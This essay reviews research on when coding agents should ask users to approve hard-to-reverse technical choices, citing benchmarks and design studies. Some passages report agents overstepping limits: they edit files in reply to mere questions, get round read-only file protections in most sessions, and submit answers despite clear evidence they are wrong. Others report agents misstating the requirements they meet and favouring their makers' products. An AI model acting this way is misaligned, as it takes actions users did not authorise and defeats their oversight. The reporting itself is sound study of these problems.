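But the rule requires much less precision than the objection implies. To decide about storage, the agent only needs to know whether a late change would take hours or weeks. It can count the files that call the database, check whether the service will hold real data, and look for outside programs that use the interface. These checks don't give an exact L, but they distinguish the storage choice from the test tool choice reliably enough. An agent whose estimates were wrong by a factor of 20 would get even the storage question wrong, and it should not choose databases unsupervised.

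An agent that can't estimate p can compare worst cases instead. Tang and colleagues define the value of a missing fact without using probabilities. They take the option whose worst result is least bad and measure how much it could still lose. If that loss is almost nothing, the agent should take the option without asking. The larger integer type that would have prevented Let's Encrypt's outage is one such option.

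The company that makes the agent, or the team that uses it, can also make these estimates beforehand and write a short list of choices that always need sign-off. A team might include where to store customers' data, which identifiers outsiders will see, and which company will handle payments. With a fixed list, the agent will sometimes interrupt a weekend project needlessly. But the list doesn't depend on the agent's judgement in the middle of a task, when it has already partly decided what to build.

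### Small choices that add up

An agent could follow the rule faithfully, ask nothing, and still leave the user with a system they would not have chosen. Twenty choices like the test tool are each worth 0.04 days of asking, or about 0.9 days together. Twenty separate questions would take two days, so the agent is right not to ask them one by one. If the user could go through a list of all twenty in 0.3 days, however, one review would be worthwhile. The agent can keep a running total of the value of the questions it has not asked, and show the list when the total exceeds what a review would take. (This assumes that the user reads the list with some care.)

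The values of asking separate questions can't simply be added up when the choices depend on each other. Suppose an agent takes login, file storage, email and three other services from one supplier. Replacing any one of them would take half a day, so asking about each is worth 0.05 days, and the agent makes all six choices without asking. Leaving the supplier altogether might take 10 days, because the six services share accounts and data. With the same probabilities, asking about the supplier is worth 1.05 days.

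Konrad and colleagues see a drawback in agents choosing services together, since nobody gets to review each one separately. But it may be better to ask the user to approve the whole package. A novice can answer "Are you happy to depend on this company?", and the answer covers all six services. The agent has to ask before choosing the first one, because Catal and colleagues found that models tend to stay with whichever supplier a project already uses.

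### Permission prompts tied to commands

Many coding agents can ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. These requests help users stop destructive commands, but they don't help users notice important early technical choices, because a request to install a framework looks like any other install request. The user sees a package name, with no indication of whether the package will format dates or determine the structure of forty endpoints. Users who have approved all installs in advance to avoid constant interruptions don't see the request at all.

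Other choices involve no special command. To give each bookmark a sequential number, the agent writes a word or two in a file it was going to create anyway. A user who approves the file has technically approved the numbering, but nothing indicated that there was a decision to make. The same system may require approval before the agent runs a harmless test, and a user who has approved thirty such requests is unlikely to read the next one closely.

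A better system would respond to what a change does to the project. Konrad and colleagues suggest comparing the dependencies in newly generated code with rules the team has declared, such as "no new database dependencies without review", and flagging violations before they spread. They also point to workflows in which the agent proposes a plan before executing anything. Instruction files and small programs that run automatically at set points in an agent's work already provide some of this, but the developer has to set them up, and the people who most need such checks are the least likely to know about them.

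A rule that agents ask before adding a dependency would seldom interrupt anyone in an established project, since the study of library use found that agents rarely add any there. In a new project, nearly every dependency is new, so the rule has to specify which kinds need approval. The rule also wouldn't cover a switch from numeric identifiers to UUIDs, which may add no dependency. Catching that switch requires a separate check on what the service shows to outsiders, such as its web addresses and response fields.

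### OpenAI's guidance on when to ask

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, lists misunderstanding the task among the main risks. To reduce that risk, the model should identify where its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions when that would help. The document also calls for extra care with tool calls whose effects are hard or impossible to reverse.

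The part about assumptions fits the storage example well. The agent chooses a hosted database on the assumption that the user accepts outside hosting, and the right choice changes if that assumption is false. The part about reversal fits less well. Its two examples, sending an email and deleting a file, are irreversible immediately. Creating an empty database is easy to undo that afternoon, so a model that judges each step by whether it can undo it now will treat this one as safe.

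OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the guidance in more detail. When instructions leave details open, the model should fill them in itself while controlling side effects. It should prefer reversible approaches, avoid irreversible actions where it can, and reduce "bad surprises", and it should balance all of this against finishing the task quickly and well. Discovering after a year that moving the bookmarks would take 15 days of work is a bad surprise. The model has to judge how to strike the balance, and the rule in this section is one way to do so.

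The same post gives a reason to write some policies down in advance: a model sees only the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation or how they will use the result. This is also the best argument for a fixed list of choices that need the user's approval. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, so none of this shows how often they ask for approval in practice.

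OpenAI has since updated the Model Spec at least twice, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version also revises the guidance on controlling and communicating side effects, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements.

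The revision may not change much for someone who asks for a bookmark service. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. One such case is whether an agent should interrupt a novice to ask about a database or spend half a day on an interface instead.

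## How well agents find the questions that matter

An agent can judge whether to ask the user about a choice only if it notices that it is making one. For example, an agent asked to build a bookmark service may start writing PostgreSQL code without comparing PostgreSQL with any alternative, in which case it can't judge whether to ask about the database.

Repeating a request may not reveal the alternatives, because every run can make the same default choice. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, found that 29 of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark leave a requirement open, even though people wrote the instructions from scratch and reviewed them. In two of these tasks, the instructions have two reasonable readings. All the audited runs of these two tasks passed the official tests, but none followed the reading used in the benchmark's own solution, so comparing only those runs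 would not have revealed that there was a choice.

In other cases, an agent sees an alternative and drops it. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes agents that consider an option that meets a requirement, then settle on one that doesn't, for a reason they find acceptable. Wang and Zhang had agents list such choices with their reasons and check each one against the task description, which raised the success rate on DeepSWE by 5.09% on average. If the description never mentions databases, the agent can't check its choice of database this way, but the list would still be useful because the agent could show it to the user.

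In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents notice missing information. They removed or obscured three to five facts in each of 300 programming and database-query tasks, and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated colleague questions. With all the facts supplied, four leading models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts. When the models had to decide when to ask for missing facts, they solved 4% to 24%. The newer GPT-5.5 reached 29%. The scoring is harsh, since an agent that misses one fact fails the whole task.

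Agents noticed more missing information when they could explore first. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the missing facts when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. However, agents didn't always ask about the problems they noticed. Trinh and colleagues classified 20 of this model's failures on those tasks as pursuing the wrong goal or making something up. In 8 of them, the model could have asked but instead submitted its answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong.

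### How CONTRA tests a question

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding good questions and compares it with three simpler ones. Direct prompting just tells the model that it may either ask a question or write the program. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) added a separate agent that looks for missing information. This raised the share of problems solved from 61.2% to 69.4% on real software problems with details removed. In *ClarifyGPT* (2023), the model writes several programs from the same request, runs them on the same inputs, and asks a question if their outputs differ. But outputs can also differ because one program has a bug, so this method produces many needless questions.

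CONTRA starts from possible questions and checks whether the answers would change the program. It has three stages, which the bookmark service can illustrate.

In the discovery stage, the model proposes questions in rounds, each with two plausible answers. One question might be whether saving the same URL twice should create one bookmark or two. In each round, the model generates questions twice, once with the existing list and once from the request alone, so that the list doesn't limit its ideas. It then merges duplicates. Discovery ends when two rounds in a row add nothing new or when it reaches a set number of rounds.

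Next, each question must pass three checks. It must concern something the program is required to do, which rules out a question about the logo. The request must also leave the answer open. A question about whether bookmarks should survive a restart fails this check because the request already says they should. To reject a question for this reason, the model must quote the sentence that answers it.

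In the last check, the model writes three separate programs for each of the two answers, then runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts as stable if at least two of the three programs for that answer agree on it. The question passes if the two answers lead to different stable outputs on at least one input. Here, one input would save the same URL twice. The question passes if most of the programs for one answer then list a single bookmark and most of those for the other list two. Requiring two programs to agree makes it less likely that a bug in one program will look like a real difference between the answers.

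In the selection stage, the agent asks up to five of the remaining questions, one at a time, and reconsiders the rest after each answer. If the user wants duplicates kept separate, for example, the agent no longer needs to ask how to merge their tags.

Fang and colleagues tested all four methods on 419 incomplete programming problems and 80 complete ones. They used four agents, each on a different model (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini). For each problem, the benchmark lists the questions an agent needs to ask. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that match a new item on the list, and recall is the share of the list that the agent covers. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. The table gives averages over the four agents.

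| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| Ask-or-Assume | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

CONTRA is clearly the best of the four, but it missed 62% of the needed questions, and the benchmark counted more than half of the questions CONTRA asked as unnecessary. The benchmark may be too strict, because it counts a sensible question as unnecessary if it isn't on the list. Several of the researchers also helped create the benchmark.

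Thinking of questions was easier than choosing among them. After a few rounds of discovery, the candidates included most of the needed questions but also a great many unnecessary ones. After the three checks, the list covered half of the needed questions, and nearly four in five of its entries were unnecessary. Selecting questions as the answers came in then more than doubled precision, the share of selected questions that were needed, to 45.4%.

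Better questions barely improved the finished programs. With GPT-5.5, CONTRA's programs passed the tests 64.6% of the time, compared with 62.5% for direct prompting. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 57.3% and 56.1%. Perhaps the models often guessed the intended behaviour without asking, or failed to follow the answers they received.

Fang and colleagues also built a plugin for Claude Code that reviews the agent's decisions after it has written the code. One model extracts decisions from the agent's own report, and a second examines the request and the code changes without access to that report. In 40 small tasks from real Python projects, the plugin listed 262 decisions, 116 of which (44%) came only from the second model. An agent's report can therefore leave out many decisions, though the researchers did not measure how many of those 116 a developer would have cared about. The plugin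 ranks decisions partly by how reversible they are, a factor the question-asking method doesn't use.

### Questioning a client before building

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses larger projects than the small problems in CONTRA's tests. Its 100 tasks are based on real software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each of which paid at least $4,000 in total. The agent receives an incomplete request and a folder of materials, then questions a client played by another AI model that knows the full requirements. The client answers only what the agent asks, and a third model checks each reply before the agent sees it.

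The agent can ask any number of questions, but once it decides to stop, it has to build the software without further help. Li and colleagues copy everything the agent has learned into two separate runs. In one, the agent writes the software, which has to pass every acceptance test. In the other, it answers questions about what the client wants, 512 in all across the 100 tasks. Keeping the runs separate prevents those 512 questions from giving the agent hints while it builds.

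Nine models took part, and none was forced to stop asking questions. When they stopped, the client had fully disclosed an average of 33.6% to 53.7% of the initially hidden requirements, depending on the model. GPT-6 Astra completed the most tasks, 67 of 100, and the weakest model completed 39. GPT-6 Astra had also helped extract the requirements and develop the tests, which might have given it a small advantage.

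Li and colleagues gave two of the models the same tasks with no client and with the full requirements.

| Tasks completed, out of 100 | No client | Questions first | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

Asking made far more difference here than in the CONTRA experiments. One likely reason is that the acceptance tests depend on details few agents could guess, such as how the client will start the program and what format its output should have. A program that gets these wrong fails the tests, however good it is otherwise. The gain from 6 to 49 therefore doesn't measure how much a user would benefit from questions about technology.

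Agents did worse when they could keep asking questions during coding. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 26 tasks that way instead of 49, and GLM-5.3 Flash completed 13 instead of 39. They also understood the requirements less well at the end. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers. This is compatible with the finding by Trinh and colleagues that agents notice gaps by exploring, because SWE-Clar's agents could read the project's files before and between questions. Together, the results favour reading the files first, then asking questions, then coding.

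Asking questions early also matches how the original clients behaved. Of the requirements that came up after the initial request, an average of 69% appeared in the first quarter of the recorded conversation.

### Choices that make no difference today

None of these tests would reliably catch an agent that picks the wrong database. Suppose one of CONTRA's candidate questions is whether the bookmark service should use a plain file or PostgreSQL. The model might drop the question at once because it doesn't concern the program's required behaviour. If the question reaches the code check, all six programs save and return the same bookmarks, so CONTRA discards it. Fang and colleagues caution that failing this check doesn't prove two answers equivalent, but the method has no other way to keep the question.

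CONTRA would also miss the choice between counting numbers and UUIDs as identifiers, even though the difference is visible in every response from the service. The three UUID programs would each generate different random UUIDs, so that answer would have no stable output to compare, and CONTRA would drop the question. Comparing only the type of identifier could fix this, but someone would first have to realise that the type matters.

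Dropping the code check altogether raised GPT-5-mini's recall from 34.6% to 38.9% but lowered its precision from 36.2% to 28.0%. The rise in recall means the check had been removing some questions labeled necessary in the benchmark.

SWE-Clar deliberately leaves the internal design to the agent. A service that keeps its data in a file can pass every acceptance test, even if the client plans to add a second server next year. Trinh and colleagues go further and exclude common engineering defaults from their missing facts, because an experienced developer could guess them. Excluding these defaults makes sense for a benchmark that needs one correct answer, but it leaves out most of the choices that agents make without asking.

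### A proposed test with later requirements

A better test would add a requirement later and measure how much earlier work the agent has to redo. The proposal below uses invented numbers.

1. Write a request that leaves one technical choice open, and build a working version for each option. All versions must pass the same tests.
2. Fill each version with a year of invented data, and add an outside script that relies on the service and that the agent cannot edit.
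3. Have the same agent add a later requirement, such as a second server, to a fresh copy of each version. Repeat this several times.
4. Record the hours of work, the changes to existing code, the records moved and any failures in the outside script.
5. Treat the choice as important if the rework differs between versions by clearly more than it varies between repeats of the same version.

For the bookmark service, the results might look like this.

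| Later requirement | Rework with a plain file | Rework with PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|
| Fast search over 100,000 bookmarks | 3 hours | 0.5 hours |
| A second server | 9 hours | 1 hour |
| A version that runs offline on a laptop | 0.5 hours | 6 hours |
| Average | 4.2 hours | 2.5 hours |

If all three requirements are equally likely, an agent that can't ask should choose PostgreSQL. If the agent can ask and the user knows which requirement is coming, it can pick the better option each time, and the average falls from 2.5 hours to 0.7. The answer saves 1.8 hours, more than the 48 minutes (0.8 hours) that the earlier example allowed for a question. The same procedure with two test tools should show almost no difference, so a question about them would be unnecessary.

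The test could then score agents on the original request, with a simulated user who knows what is coming. The score would be the rework plus the time the user spends answering questions. An agent that asks nothing but puts the storage behind a good interface could also do well, as it should.

The benchmark by Orlanski and colleagues already adds requirements in stages, so the format is practical. Choosing the later requirements is harder. If every task ends with a second server, agents will learn to ask only about servers. Real projects would be a better source of requirements. The Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar include clients who changed their minds, but Li and colleagues kept only the final version of each requirement and did not publish the conversations. They list changing requirements as future work.

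Counting hours would also understate some kinds of rework. An agent may update an interface in ten minutes but break forty customers' scripts, so the test should report failures outside the project separately.

### Training agents to ask

Telling a model to ask when it is unsure doesn't work very well. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) tried this with a small model on questions about financial tables. When the prompt let the model choose, it asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. They then trained the model, rewarding it for asking about ambiguous questions and penalizing it for asking about clear ones or not asking about ambiguous ones. After training, it asked on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones.

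Similar training works for code. Trinh and colleagues gave a model 0.3 points for each question about a missing fact and subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, they added the share of missing facts it had found to its score. If a task lacks four facts and the agent asks five questions, three of them useful, it scores 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 3/4 = 1.45. After training on 120 tasks, the model asked better questions and solved more new tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions about software, and vice versa, though by less.

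In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model to write questions for a separate coding agent. They rewarded the model for specific questions that a user could answer, that weren't already answered in the request, and that covered the kinds of information most closely linked to success.

| Who asked the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
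| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| The trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full description | 41.6% | 0 |

Without the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking no questions. Whether users can answer a question matters for technical choices, because a novice may not know whether the service needs PostgreSQL but can easily say whether several people will use it at once.

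The penalty for bothering the user also needs to be set carefully. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) describes a reward that subtracts 0.1 for each question that takes the user moderate effort and 0.5 for each one that takes a lot. Asking where customers' data may go could prevent a serious problem, but the larger penalty would discourage the question if the user had to check a contract to answer it.

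*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much each question helps. From the same point in a task, the agent continues several times with the answer to a question and several times without it, and the question's value is the difference in the average result. A small model trained this way had the highest average score in all ten test settings, none of which involved writing software.

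Agents still have trouble knowing when to stop asking questions. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) reports that training teaches agents what to ask more readily than when to stop. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) addresses this by training coding models with a fixed limit on the expected cost of their questions.

Training can only teach agents to ask about information that the reward scheme defines as missing. Under Trinh and colleagues' scheme, an agent would lose 0.1 points for asking which database to use unless someone had registered the database as a missing fact, which their rules don't allow for ordinary defaults. Training on such tasks could make agents less likely to mention the choices that are hardest to reverse. Huang and colleagues' method could avoid this if the result included rework from a later requirement, as in the proposed test. That would be slow, because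 the agent would have to build and then modify a whole service many times to estimate the value of a single question.

### When the user asks the question

A developer who sees PostgreSQL in a new project might ask, "Why not just use a file?" The agent should explain and wait, but it may start replacing the database. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested how often agents treat such questions as instructions. They cut off 100 real coding sessions partway and had an AI model play the user from there. In one scenario, the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions and never requested a change.

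Kimi K3 edited, created or deleted files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When a user asked why the program silently used a fallback instead of stopping, Kimi K3 agreed with the criticism and edited three files, adding a change nobody had mentioned. When asked how feasible something was, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied that it had already built it.

These counts include harmless edits. A person who checked ten of the verdicts disagreed with three because the agent had changed only comments or documentation. Lim and Neo kept the strict definition, which counts edits to any file. If the sample is typical, roughly half of the flagged sessions did not change how the program works, though ten cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

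In another scenario, agents had to edit a read-only file, and all three models tried to get around the protection in 87% to 94% of sessions. Lim and Neo then added a rule against this to the project's instruction file. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro completely stopped trying to get around the protection, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 sessions. A written rule such as "ask before adding a database" may therefore work well with some agents and fail occasionally with others. It is safest for the agent's software to block the change until the user has approved it, since an agent that mistakes a user's question for an instruction could also mistake one for approval.

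## How to put a technical choice to the user

A user can approve a database without understanding what the choice commits them to. Their approval lets the agent continue, but it doesn't correct any mistake in the choice, and the user may be as surprised a year later as if the agent had never asked. The usefulness of the user's answer depends a lot on how and when the agent asks.

### What a request for sign-off contains

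Sign-off is a user's explicit approval of a specific choice before the agent builds on it. A good request for it contains:

- the choice, in one sentence
- two or three real alternatives
- what each alternative makes hard later
- how much work it takes to switch, now and after a year
- the agent's recommendation and the reason for it
- the last moment to decide cheaply

An agent can easily list alternatives that aren't real options. *A-SAW* (Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider, 2026) describes a large software company where an agent drafts architecture documents for new features. For each decision, the agent must name at least one alternative and say why it was rejected. When an AI model scored 13 of these documents, 12 got full marks for considering alternatives. But the scoring covered only the quality of the documentation, not whether the decisions were right. An agent could meet the same requirement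 by rejecting something nobody would pick, such as keeping the bookmarks in an email folder. An alternative is real if the agent can name a likely situation in which it would be the best choice.

When it asks, the agent should also say what it doesn't know. Klatt and colleagues had their agent leave a visible "to do" marker wherever it lacked information, instead of filling the gap with something plausible.

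An agent could send an engineer this request about the bookmark service. The prices, dates and estimates in both examples are invented.

> Where should the service store its bookmarks? A file on the server needs no setup, but it would be hard to add a second server later or to let many people save bookmarks at once. PostgreSQL on your own server leaves room to grow and keeps the data with you, but someone would have to handle backups, upgrades and repairs for as long as the service runs. A hosting company would run PostgreSQL for about $25 a month, including backups and upgrades, but it would be hard to promise a future customer that their data never leaves your servers. Switching takes less than an hour today. After a year of use it could take 15 working days, mostly to move the bookmarks and check them while people keep adding more. I recommend the hosting company, assuming that several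 people will use the service and nobody wants to run a database. The project's files don't show whether that is true, or whether a contract limits where the data can go. Could you decide before the first users arrive on Thursday? I'll keep working on the web addresses until then.

For someone who can't program, the second version asks about the facts that decide between these options and explains what follows from each answer.

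> Your answers to two questions will settle where to keep your bookmarks. Will anyone besides you use the service in the next year? Have you promised anyone that their information will stay on your own computers, or does a rule at work require it? If only you will use it, a file on your own computer is enough, and it's free. If other people will use it too, it's usually best to have a hosting company look after the bookmarks and keep spare copies, for about $25 a month. If a promise or a rule forbids that, the bookmarks can stay on your own computer, but someone will have to look after the program that stores them. Changing your mind is easy until people start saving bookmarks on Thursday. A year from now it could take three weeks of work, and a mistake could lose some of the bookmarks. If you aren't sure about the first question, the hosting company is the safer choice. If you aren't sure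 about the second, it would be best to find out before Thursday.

In the second version, which doesn't mention PostgreSQL, the user approves a monthly bill, an outside company holding the data, or a job that someone will have to do. They can judge all of these.

Both deadlines depend on when real data arrives. For the identifier type, the deadline would be the day a customer first saves a link.

### Approval without attention

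According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission requests they get from Claude Code. Most requests are for routine commands that deserve approval, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But in a test with 1,053 paid testers, one request partway through each session showed an obviously dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when the request came early in the session, but only about 5% did when it came after 50 or more others. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

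The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a reason to publish these figures, because it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Installing an ordinary framework is none of these, which means many users will no longer see even the uninformative install request. To get approval for a framework, an agent has to ask separately.

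Users pay more attention to plans than to permission requests. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of these rejections may just be requests for a small change, but users clearly don't approve plans by reflex. The agent should therefore ask about storage early and present the question as a decision about the plan, so that the user doesn't mistake it for another permission request.

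The consultancy Thoughtworks sees a similar danger for developers who run several agents at once. Its *Technology Radar* (2026), a twice-yearly review of software tools and practices, warns that when people can't keep up with reviewing, oversight may turn into "human-in-the-loop theater", which Thoughtworks' *Human-in-the-loop theater* defines as "an empty approval step rather than a real check". The warning is based on the experience of Thoughtworks' own teams, and the company gives no figures for how often this happens.

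Klatt and colleagues had 13 architects and engineers generate an architecture document with an agent and review it, all within about half an hour. Eleven of the 13 said they would not accept such a document unless a person had reviewed it. But one participant felt no ownership of the result, explaining, "I just clicked and asked the question". Another warned that people may skip the review because the documents look so professional.

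Nine of the participants found or suspected at least one specific error, and one document described the wrong component. The four who noticed nothing all lacked both knowledge of the feature and time for review. A novice with a new web service is in the same position. A longer, better-written explanation may make them more confident in the agent's choice without helping them notice what is wrong with it.

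Approval from an owner who didn't understand the choice can be worse than no approval. If the project's records show that the owner agreed to the database, the next person or agent on the project may treat the matter as settled.

### Recommendation first, last or not at all

People tend to keep whatever option is preselected for them. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out of it. On average, the default shifted decisions by 0.68 standard deviations. In studies with only two possible answers, that meant the share of people who ended up with an option was 27 percentage points higher when it was preselected.

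Suppose a form lets users store the bookmarks on their own server or with a hosting company. When their own server is preselected, 40 of 100 users choose the hosting company. If the hosting company were preselected instead, an average default effect would raise that number to 67. The answers of at least 27 users would depend on which option the agent had preselected, so the agent would learn little about what they need from their approval.

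The effect varied widely in size. It was statistically significant in 46 of the 58 cases, absent or too small to detect in ten, and reversed in two. Defaults worked better when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo. An agent's choice can look like both, since the agent seems like an expert and may already have written the PostgreSQL code when it asks. This explanation is less certain than the overall effect, because two trained raters had to judge from each study's design how its default might have worked.

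The studies covered subjects such as organ donation and shopping, so the 27-point figure may be too high or too low for choices about databases. A recommendation also differs from a preselected answer, and Jachimowicz and colleagues did not compare different positions for a recommendation, so the best position is a matter of judgement.

Putting the recommendation first saves the user time, which suits choices where a mistake would do little harm. But the user may then read the alternatives as reasons for a decision the agent has already made. Similarly, the architects Borowa and colleagues interviewed often stuck with the first solution they heard about. Leaving out the recommendation avoids this problem and works for an engineer who knows more about the company than the agent does, but a novice would have to guess or ask the agent what it thinks.

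When a choice justifies interrupting the user, the agent should usually give its recommendation last, after the alternatives and their drawbacks. If the choice is especially hard to reverse and the user is an engineer, the agent could ask for the user's answer before giving its own. A disagreement would then often reveal a fact that one of them lacked. This takes an extra round of messages, so it makes sense for choosing a main supplier but not a test tool. With a novice, the agent can base its recommendation on the user's answers, as in the second example.

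Wherever the agent puts its recommendation, it shouldn't preselect an answer or treat silence as consent. Jachimowicz and colleagues mention active choice, in which people must choose for themselves, as an alternative to defaults. They also cite a study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever set the defaults, so users who trust an agent completely may be the easiest to steer. Since Catal and colleagues found that models often favour their own makers' products, the agent should disclose when it recommends a product from its model's maker.

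### The Aporia experiment

In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that asks many small questions before it writes any code. The programmer types a goal into Aporia, an extension for the code editor VS Code, and it asks yes/no questions about how the new feature should behave. For a website that manages papers submitted to a conference, one question is whether to hide reviewers' names from authors. The programmer can open a question to see arguments and links to the relevant code, then answer it, add a comment or dismiss it.

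Each answer goes into a lasting list called the Decision Bank, where the programmer can edit or withdraw it. Programmers can also add decisions that Aporia didn't ask about. For every decision, Aporia writes tests that check whether the finished code follows it. Once the programmer is satisfied with the list, Aporia writes the code and runs the tests.

In early trials of Aporia, too many questions at once overwhelmed people and too few left them waiting, so it shows five at a time. The first versions also required a written answer to every question, which took too much effort.

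In the main experiment, 14 people (six professional engineers and eight students) each spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code, which wrote a plan for them to approve and only occasionally asked questions. Both tools used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each task added a feature to the conference website. One feature limited who could see which information about a paper, and the other suggested suitable reviewers. The researchers varied the order of the tools and tasks.

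Afterwards, without access to the code or the website, participants described the rules their program followed. Kasibatla and colleagues then compared these descriptions with the code.

| | Aporia | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Rules described per person | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| Described rules that contradicted the code | 4.7% | 12.1% |
| Rules in the code that the person left out | 1.7 | 2.6 |

A contradiction can be serious. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the code let them open a paper's PDF.

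The difference in contradictions was statistically significant, but the difference in omissions could be due to chance. These averages amount to roughly 7 contradictions with Aporia and 18 with Claude Code across all participants. One confused participant could account for several of those contradictions, and Kasibatla and colleagues describe no adjustment for this, so their statistics overstate how certain the result is.

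Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code, but rated the mental effort about the same. Nine said Aporia's questions raised points they had not thought of. After using Claude Code, seven began to doubt their design while describing it. One admitted, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan." Kasibatla and colleagues saw no such doubts after people had used Aporia.

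The Decision Bank was the most popular feature, with an average rating of 4.4 out of 5, and the questions scored 4.1. The tests scored only 3.3, and 11 of the 14 participants said they did not always look at them. People could skim the list of decisions in seconds, but they found the tests too long to read closely.

Participants didn't always think through the questions they were asked. One admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of them. Another would normally have rejected a limit of three reviewers per paper but accepted it because the existing code had one. That participant may have sensibly wanted consistency, but the choice also fits the finding that defaults have a stronger effect when they look like the status quo.

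Yes/no questions make it especially easy to agree without reading. The request to the engineer avoids this by naming three places for the bookmarks, so the engineer can't just answer "yes". Kasibatla and colleagues also suggest trying lists of alternatives, but a user can still pick the recommended one without reading the rest.

Like CONTRA, Aporia in its present form would miss the choice of storage for the bookmark service, because it only handles decisions about behaviour that a test can check. The lasting list would suit such choices well, but the tests would have to check something other than behaviour, such as which parts of the code use the database directly. The experiment also provides little evidence about long projects, since each task took under half an hour and nobody had to keep working with the result.

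### Decisions that professionals keep for themselves

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers work with agents and surveyed 99 others, all with at least three years of professional experience. "Vibing" in the title means trusting an agent's code instead of reviewing it carefully. Fifty of the survey respondents mentioned that they set the architectural requirements and design themselves. Eleven of the 13 observed developers were building new features, and all 11 controlled the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised the agent's draft, and one had the agent polish a plan written by people.

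The survey's open questions also produced opinions on which tasks suit agents. The table shows how many respondents called each task suitable or unsuitable.

| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Writing routine starter code | 25 | 0 |
| Starting a new project | 10 | 4 |
| High-level plans, such as architecture | 13 | 23 |
| Choosing technologies | 1 | 4 |
| Business rules and specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
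| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 |

Only five people mentioned choosing technologies, so that row is weak evidence by itself. The answers are also opinions from autumn 2025, and agents have become far more capable since. But Huang and colleagues recruited respondents through AI-related projects on GitHub, so these developers were probably keener on agents than most.

Ten respondents were happy to let an agent start a new project, which is when it picks the framework and the database. A developer who thinks of this stage as routine setup may hand over those choices without noticing. The agent may therefore need to ask for sign-off on them, even from professionals who would never let an agent design their architecture.

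Two of the observed developers, both working on unfamiliar tasks, kept control by watching what the agent tried to install and rejecting some of it, without necessarily reading the code. This takes much less time than a full review, but the developer needs enough general experience to recognise a dependency that matters. A novice would need the agent to point it out.

### Plans, questions and records

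An agent can present its choices to the user in a long plan, in separate questions, or in decision records the user reads afterwards.

| | Long plan | Separate questions | Records read afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the user sees a choice | Before the agent writes code | Before the agent writes code | After the agent has built on it |
| Main advantage | Shows how the choices fit together | Draws attention to each choice | Interrupts nobody |
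| Main weakness | Important choices are hard to spot | Leaves out whatever the agent didn't think to ask | A change already takes more work |

In a long plan, the sentence that picks a hosted database looks much like the sentence that names a folder. Several people in the Aporia experiment had trouble finding earlier decisions in Claude Code's plans and messages. One practitioner whom Klatt and colleagues interviewed estimated that it takes at least a day to read, understand and correct a generated document. Another used to review whether a design would work in production but now checked "whether the arrow is correct" in a diagram.

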